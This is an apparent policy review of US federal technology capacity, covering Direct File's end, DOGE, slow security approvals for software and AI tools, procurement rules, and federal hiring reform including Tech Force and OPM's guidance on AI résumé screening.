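Direct File started late because the Biden administration spent about a year and a half debating and studying the idea before deciding to build it, according to Economic Security Project's *The story of Direct File and tax access reform*. Adeyemo regretted that the program had so little time to prove itself. He said more than 300,000 people used it in 2025, although the Trump administration did not advertise it. That April, Hussein reported in *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly wants to kill the IRS tool* (2025) that the administration planned to end the program. The IRS had done so by November, according to Marketplace's *What the end of the Direct File means to a person* (2025).

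People still dispute why Direct File ended. Democracy Journal's *The Taxman Cometh*, which argues for bringing it back, reports that the Treasury called it a duplicate of Free File, an existing program run with private tax companies. Brookings' *The battle over Direct File* (2025) attributes Republican opposition to lobbying by the tax preparation industry and to a dislike of expanding public services. Critics cite low use. According to Washington Examiner's *The IRS is expanding its power*, 30 million taxpayers qualified for the first season, 423,450 signed up and 140,803 filed. The total is weak evidence against the program because the IRS kept it small on purpose. Stronger evidence is that two-thirds of those who signed up did not file, and that the Treasury's inspector general found users disliked the site's complexity and how few tax situations it covered.

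Pahlka recommends starting with a narrow first version, which can look like a failure if judged by its number of users in the first year. A product launched this way needs political support for long enough to grow, and Direct File lost that support after two seasons. Some of the people who worked on Direct File have since written down their lessons for any future team in Economic Security Project's *The Future of Tax Filing*.

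USDS didn't survive in its old form either. Singer said it had about 200 people before Trump returned to office, 15 of whom worked on the FAFSA. They usually came from private companies for two or three years, and they avoided running programs because they knew they would leave. DOGE replaced USDS in 2025. Adeyemo had hoped DOGE would bring in technologists and expand Direct File. Ruiz, a critic of DOGE's aid cuts, suggested to him that its partisan image and rapid firings had made people on the left more skeptical of replacing federal workers with AI. Ruiz later told Singer that Tech Force, a newer federal program, looked a lot like the old USDS.

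Agencies have also lost many of their own staff. The IRS lost 31,000 workers between January 2025 and January 2026, according to an inspector general's figure in Washington Monthly's *How Trump and DOGE Broke the IRS* (2026), though many of them would not have worked on software. At the student aid office, fewer than half of the staff who ran the website and app, provided IT support and did certain other work remained, according to another inspector general cited by Fortune (2026). The Education Department disputed that report's accuracy and said it left out staffing changes after March 2025.

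### Why security approval takes so long

Pahlka, Singer, Nitze and Adeyemo did not discuss the authority to operate (ATO), the government's security approval for software. Carroll (2026) describes it in detail in *Outpaced*, a CSET report that deals mainly with the military, although the same law applies to civilian agencies. Carroll found no reliable figures on how long approvals take. She relied on government documents, the experiences of people who had been through the process, and a hypothetical program to buy AI-controlled drones.

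Her main finding is that much of the delay for a new product comes before anyone examines the software. The program first has to find an official with the authority to approve it. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen such officials, no public directory lists them, and one program found a backlog of more than a year. The program then has to learn what the official wants. The standard federal catalog contains more than 1,000 security controls, and several hundred apply to a typical military system. Each official may care most about a small subset but rarely writes it down, and the forms may be on a website that outsiders can't open. A cybersecurity firm that reviewed 20 of these projects found that some took up to 36 months and that more than half lost time waiting for access to such sites.

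The approving officials have little reason to hurry. They may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a few staff, and they answer for security breaches but usually not for delays. They risk little by asking for another document, but approving a system that hackers later break into can damage their careers. Some also want every control in place before launch, because they fear that a program will neglect security once it is approved. That demand pushes developers back toward waterfall. Later updates may need another review, so a team that wants to improve its software every week may have to wait months.

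Reformers have worked on the problem since about 2013. In 2018 an Air Force software unit obtained a continuous ATO, which approves the process for developing and testing code, so the unit can release updates without a new approval each time. A 2019 fast track helped programs that run on cloud systems the government has already approved. Carroll thinks such reforms helped, but mostly after a program had its first approval. They did little for a newcomer still looking for the right official, and most did not change officials' incentives. She sees the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 as the exception because it sets timelines and requires written reasons for delays. It is too early to know whether the military will enforce it.

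Carroll wants to keep the approval. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, had proposed letting systems skip compliance checks before launch, and she objected that a fine cannot undo a leak of sensitive data. She would rather officials publish their most important controls and then use AI to attack approved systems continuously to find weaknesses. She admits that AI can make mistakes, that people may trust it too much, and that a collection of known weaknesses would be valuable to an enemy.

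### Which obstacles also apply to AI

Carroll expects an ATO to be harder to get for AI tools than for other software. Many assessors already struggle with ordinary cloud software, and evaluating a model's training data takes skills that the usual paperwork did not require. In her hypothetical drone program, the assessor asks for documents that nobody can produce because of how the model works. An approval also covers a particular use by particular people, so another agency generally can't rely on it for a different purpose. If civilian agencies have the same trouble, the AI Action Plan's proposal to pass AI tools from one agency to another will save less time than it appears to.

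The purchasing problems also apply to AI, since M-25-22 adds its own steps to the general rules that Adeyemo found slow. An agency that commissions its own system to review disability files will also need someone who can decide what the rules mean. An agency has much less to do when it buys a ready-made chatbot, since the vendor has already designed it.

Pahlka commented on AI once in her Statecraft interview. Some people like the idea of AI choosing job candidates, and she said this was "doubling down on the dysfunction" of officials who don't want to take responsibility for a decision. M-25-21 addresses part of her concern by requiring someone to sign for the risk of each high-impact tool, but a signature does not show that the person understands the tool well enough to question it.

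The link between poor data and AI is less direct. Statecraft's data essay mentions AI only as a source of fake survey responses. But agencies must test their high-impact AI tools, and an agency with incomplete records will find it harder to tell whether an error came from the tool or the record.

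## The case for changing how government hires: Scott Kupor, Judge Glock and Jennifer Pahlka

An agency has to hire people to decide what its software should do, engineers to judge vendors' code, and assessors to evaluate AI models. Some of Ruiz's guests think the shortage of such people matters more than anything else. OMB can order an agency to test a high-impact tool, but if nobody there knows how, the agency will at best fill in the form. A bigger budget can pay for a better vendor, but it doesn't help the agency check that vendor's work. The shortage also tends to perpetuate itself, because an agency without good engineers usually can't recognize good ones when hiring.

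Scott Kupor runs OPM, the government's human resources department. In Statecraft's *99.8% of Federal Employees Get Good Performance Reviews*, published in December 2025, he said the government would not meet its needs in technology and AI unless it recruited more people early in their careers.

### What happens to a technical vacancy

Pahlka described the usual hiring process to Statecraft in 2024. Suppose a manager needs a programmer and a thousand people apply. An HR specialist, who may know nothing about programming, first looks for résumés whose wording matches the job description. Hiring managers have told Pahlka that some applicants paste in the description without changing the formatting, and go to the top of the list. The specialist then asks the remaining applicants to rate their own skills, and keeps those who call themselves masters of everything, perhaps a hundred people. The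 specialist applies veterans' preference, a legal advantage for people who served in the military, and sends the manager about ten names before anyone has checked whether those applicants can program.

The manager often rejects the whole list. Pahlka said that half of federal hiring actions end with nobody hired, though she didn't give a source. She thinks the process hurts veterans too, because managers learn to distrust a list made up entirely of veterans and never see the skilled veterans who described themselves honestly. She reads the law as requiring agencies to apply veterans' preference after a real test of skill, which she considers fair.

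Her best example is Jack Cable, a programmer who won Hack the Pentagon, a contest to find security holes in the military's systems. He then applied to the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon's own technology team, with a résumé that listed the programming languages he knew. The Pentagon turned him down about five times. Someone advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a year and apply again.

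Glock confirmed much of this in Statecraft's *Four Ways to Fix Government HR*, but he said keyword searches and self-ratings were rarer than they used to be, and that outsiders can't easily tell how common they are. He put more blame on the separation between HR and the hiring manager. For example, David Shulkin, a former head of the VA, would urge people to apply, never see their applications again, and instead receive candidates with no experience in health care.

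Pahlka also spoke of hires that take nine months. OPM's chief information officer put the current average at 87 days, according to Government Executive, but an average time to hire leaves out searches in which the manager hires nobody.

### Why specialists don't choose

Pahlka traces the process to an overly literal idea of fairness. Congress replaced political patronage with hiring on merit in the late 1800s, and HR offices came to think that merit meant treating every applicant identically. They considered comparing résumés objective but worried that asking an expert which of two people is the better programmer would let in bias.

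Kupor gave a more specific cause. Around 1981 the government settled a lawsuit over a civil service exam on which minority applicants scored lower, and agreed to stop using the exam. Agencies then avoided other tests for fear of being sued again, and relied instead on what applicants said about themselves. The settlement ended in the summer of 2025. A 2024 law, the Chance to Compete Act, had already directed agencies to assess skills and involve specialists.

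Pahlka's preferred alternative is the subject matter expert qualifying assessment, in which people who do the job assess the applicants. Agencies can combine it with pooled hiring. If several agencies need data scientists, they advertise once for 50 or 100, assess all the applicants together, and interview from the pool. She said agencies that had tried the method found it very effective, and that it needed no new law.

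The method still spread slowly. Pahlka blamed leaders who never told HR offices that a good hire mattered more than the rules in their manuals, and she had heard that OPM was weakening the method as it expanded. Shortly after the interview, the Biden administration announced more skills-based hiring for some technology jobs but still let candidates assess themselves.

Kupor was working on the same problem two years later. In December 2025 OPM had made more progress on tests of teamwork and personality than on tests of technical skill, and he hoped to buy existing tests for jobs such as software developer. In Statecraft's *Merit vs. Tenure*, from June 2026, he said that pooled hiring was "still not that familiar to government". OPM can recruit good candidates, but a manager in a field office still has to be willing to choose from someone else's list. Glock would let that manager ignore OPM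 altogether. He pointed to Texas, which has no central HR office, and thought OPM's services should be optional for agencies. That could work well for a large department with its own engineers, but a small agency with nobody who can assess programmers probably needs the pool.

### Cuts, rehiring and ratings

While OPM was trying to recruit, the government was shrinking. Kupor said a little over 300,000 people would leave in 2025, cutting the workforce from about 2.4 million to 2.1 million. Agencies dismissed only about 25,000 of them. Most of the rest accepted offers to resign or retire early, or left through ordinary attrition. Ruiz replied that the administration had pushed hard for people to go, and Kupor agreed that it had wanted a smaller workforce.

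Ruiz also listed agencies that had rehired people, including the IRS, which took back thousands, and the National Weather Service, which brought back about 100 meteorologists. Kupor said companies make the same mistakes when they cut staff, and he didn't consider this a failure of the process. By June he was more critical of the main resignation program, which gave people about eight months' pay. He called it necessary but crude, because an agency can't always control who leaves. Engineers with good offers elsewhere may well have been among the first to leave.

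He blamed the rules for formal layoffs, under which an agency ranks people mainly by length of service and veteran status. His proposed replacement starts with each person's last three performance ratings, adds points for veterans, and uses length of service only to break ties. This should protect talented newcomers, but only if ratings separate strong performers from weak ones. In 2024 only 0.2 percent of employees were rated below "fully successful", and 70 percent received one of the top two grades. Noah Peters, Kupor's adviser, admitted that the ratings barely distinguish people. Until that changes, many layoffs would still depend on veteran status and years of service.

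John Kamensky was Vice President Al Gore's deputy on Reinventing Government, the Clinton administration's earlier effort to simplify the government and reduce its staff. In Statecraft's *How to Build the '90s DOGE*, he explained that the plan was to simplify the rules for hiring and buying so that agencies would need fewer people to administer them. But "Congress ate dessert first", he said, cutting the people and leaving the rules in place. The Niskanen Center's *From Gore to DOGE* likewise concludes that the staff cuts came before the reforms that were supposed to make them possible.

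Some agencies stopped hiring, which Kamensky said left a gap in experience for about 20 years, especially in procurement. Ruiz added that the share of federal workers under 35 fell by about 10 percent over the period. A gap among contracting staff would matter for AI, because under M-25-22 they are supposed to protect the government's data and prevent lock-in. Kamensky thought DOGE was repeating the mistake and that its staff expected AI to "fix it all". Agencies still need people to buy AI and check what it does, even if it can do much of the work of those who left.

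### Tech Force

In December 2025 OPM launched Tech Force, which brings mostly early-career technologists into agencies for two years. OPM presented it as part of the AI Action Plan's implementation. The first group was to have 1,000 people. OPM assesses applicants and sends agencies shared lists to choose from, much as Pahlka recommended. The third list brought the pool to more than 700, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force* coverage.

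FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) gives the most recent figures:

| Date in 2026 | People who had started work |
|---|---|
| May | 10 |
| June | about 60 |
| 17 November | about 500 |

By May OPM had hired roughly 200 people, so most of them were still waiting to start. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained in June that onboarding took too long. Kupor, a former venture capitalist, called federal hiring a "heavyweight process" in Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The program is still large by federal standards. President Biden's AI talent surge hired around 250 people in a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

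Veterans' preference has caused trouble here too. Pete Waterman directs FedRAMP, which sets security standards for the cloud products agencies use. Nextgov's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (2026) quotes him as writing that even Tech Force made his team offer jobs to all the veterans before considering anyone else. This goes beyond Pahlka's complaint, since OPM had already vetted these candidates. Kupor told Statecraft that veterans usually get five to ten extra points out of 100, but Peters added that a separate law puts disabled veterans at the top of the list. GSA placed Waterman on leave over his comments, and he returned on 27 August, according to MeriTalk. Other officials may now be more reluctant to describe their hiring problems in public.

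Kupor also wants a third of new hires to be early in their careers. About 7 percent of federal workers are under 30, compared with 22 or 23 percent elsewhere. His methods include student job sites and postings shared by several agencies. Newhouse (2026) points out in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that the Biden administration also used these methods.

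### Does job protection keep good people out?

Pahlka, Glock and Kupor all think agencies should be able to fire poor performers more easily. Glock said removing a very bad employee takes an estimated six to twelve months. The guests disagree about Schedule F, a plan from Trump's first term to remove job protections from career staff in policy-related posts. Pahlka called it dangerous and compared it to a nuclear bomb, though she also found the existing system intolerable. Trump revived the plan as Schedule Policy/Career, and in June 2026 he made 8,000 employees removable at will, Government Executive reported.

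Glock considered the new version mostly an improvement. He argued that an administration can remove people more easily but must still fill their jobs through the ordinary hiring process, so it can't simply install supporters. That requirement limits whom the administration can bring in, but it does little to protect a career official the administration wants to punish.

Glock's main evidence comes from the states. *Radical Civil Service Reform Is Not Radical* (Glock and Mukherjee, 2025) draws lessons from states that loosened their rules, some of which moved to at-will employment, where a manager can dismiss someone without proving cause. Glock cited a 2002 study of Texas, Florida and Georgia, a 2013 study of HR managers in six states, and a dissertation that compared states with and without reforms. Managers generally liked the new systems, and only 5 to 10 percent of people in one survey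 remembered politics affecting a hiring decision.

Glock said this evidence was "not absolutely airtight". Most of it is surveys, and managers have an obvious reason to like rules that give them more power. Good government in Texas or Florida may also have other causes. *At-Will Employment* (Piper, 2026), a report for the Partnership for Public Service, adds that states usually adopted at-will employment together with other changes, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Texas and Georgia also kept appeals for employees who think they were wrongly fired, but moved them inside each agency. Under Schedule Policy/Career, employees lose any right to appeal, according to the same report, so the states' experience is weak evidence that the federal version is safe.

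Ruiz raised a problem that matters more for recruiting engineers. Federal jobs traditionally offered security in return for limited pay, so if the security goes and the pay limit stays, talented people have less reason to come. Glock replied that people who care most about security tend to be weaker performers, but he conceded that some excellent people value it and that agencies would need to pay more. He noted that the job title "computer operator" can cover both someone who knows what a spreadsheet is and someone programming the most advanced AI systems. Managers in Florida or South Carolina can pay the AI programmer far more, but most federal managers can't. Kupor can approve higher salaries for up to 800 people with critical skills, but only Congress can raise the top of the main pay scale.

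### Letting AI choose the candidates

AI could plausibly do better than a keyword search. A language model might have identified Cable's list of programming languages as relevant. Pahlka worries that AI would let officials avoid responsibility, which she thinks they already tend to do. She told Statecraft that decisions are "a hot potato in government" because whoever makes one takes a risk, so officials prefer to say that the process produced the result.

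M-25-21's safeguards normally cover AI that screens applicants, but OPM's August 2026 guidance allows for exceptions. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* says that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the matter and supplies the justification. Human oversight alone doesn't meet that standard. ExecutiveGov reports that when AI is used to screen résumés, the official must look at the underlying record and not rely solely on the AI's summary.

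In principle this answers Pahlka, because a person has to be responsible for the decision. But MeriTalk reports that OPM also wants agencies to use AI to help cut the average time to hire to 80 days, and reading a thousand applications independently would use up much of the time saved. A busy official will be tempted to read only the résumés the tool ranked highest, in which case the tool would have made the decision for everyone else.

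### AI skills in federal jobs

Brookings searched more than 56,000 federal technical job listings posted since 2016. Just over 1,600, or slightly under 3 percent, mentioned AI skills. The number rose from none in 2016 to 184 in 2021 and 318 in 2024, when it was about 8 percent of technical listings. From the start of 2025 until the study came out in April 2026, agencies posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

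Listings are an imperfect measure of hiring because one listing can fill many jobs through a pool of applicants, and Brookings found that some recent postings for people to speed up AI adoption didn't mention AI. But overall hiring fell along with the AI listings, and the government may also have lost many of the AI specialists it had just recruited. At least a quarter of the AI listings dated from 2024 or later, and new employees can spend up to three years on probation, when agencies can dismiss them most easily. Brookings could not determine how many of these recruits left.

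The agencies' AI inventories suggest that the remaining staff may need help finishing projects. Agencies' own staff and contractors each did about half the development on projects not yet in use, but contractors worked on 72 percent of the projects in full use. Brookings thinks newer projects may rely more on agencies' own staff because those staff have become more capable, or agencies may be able to build prototypes but need vendors to make them usable.
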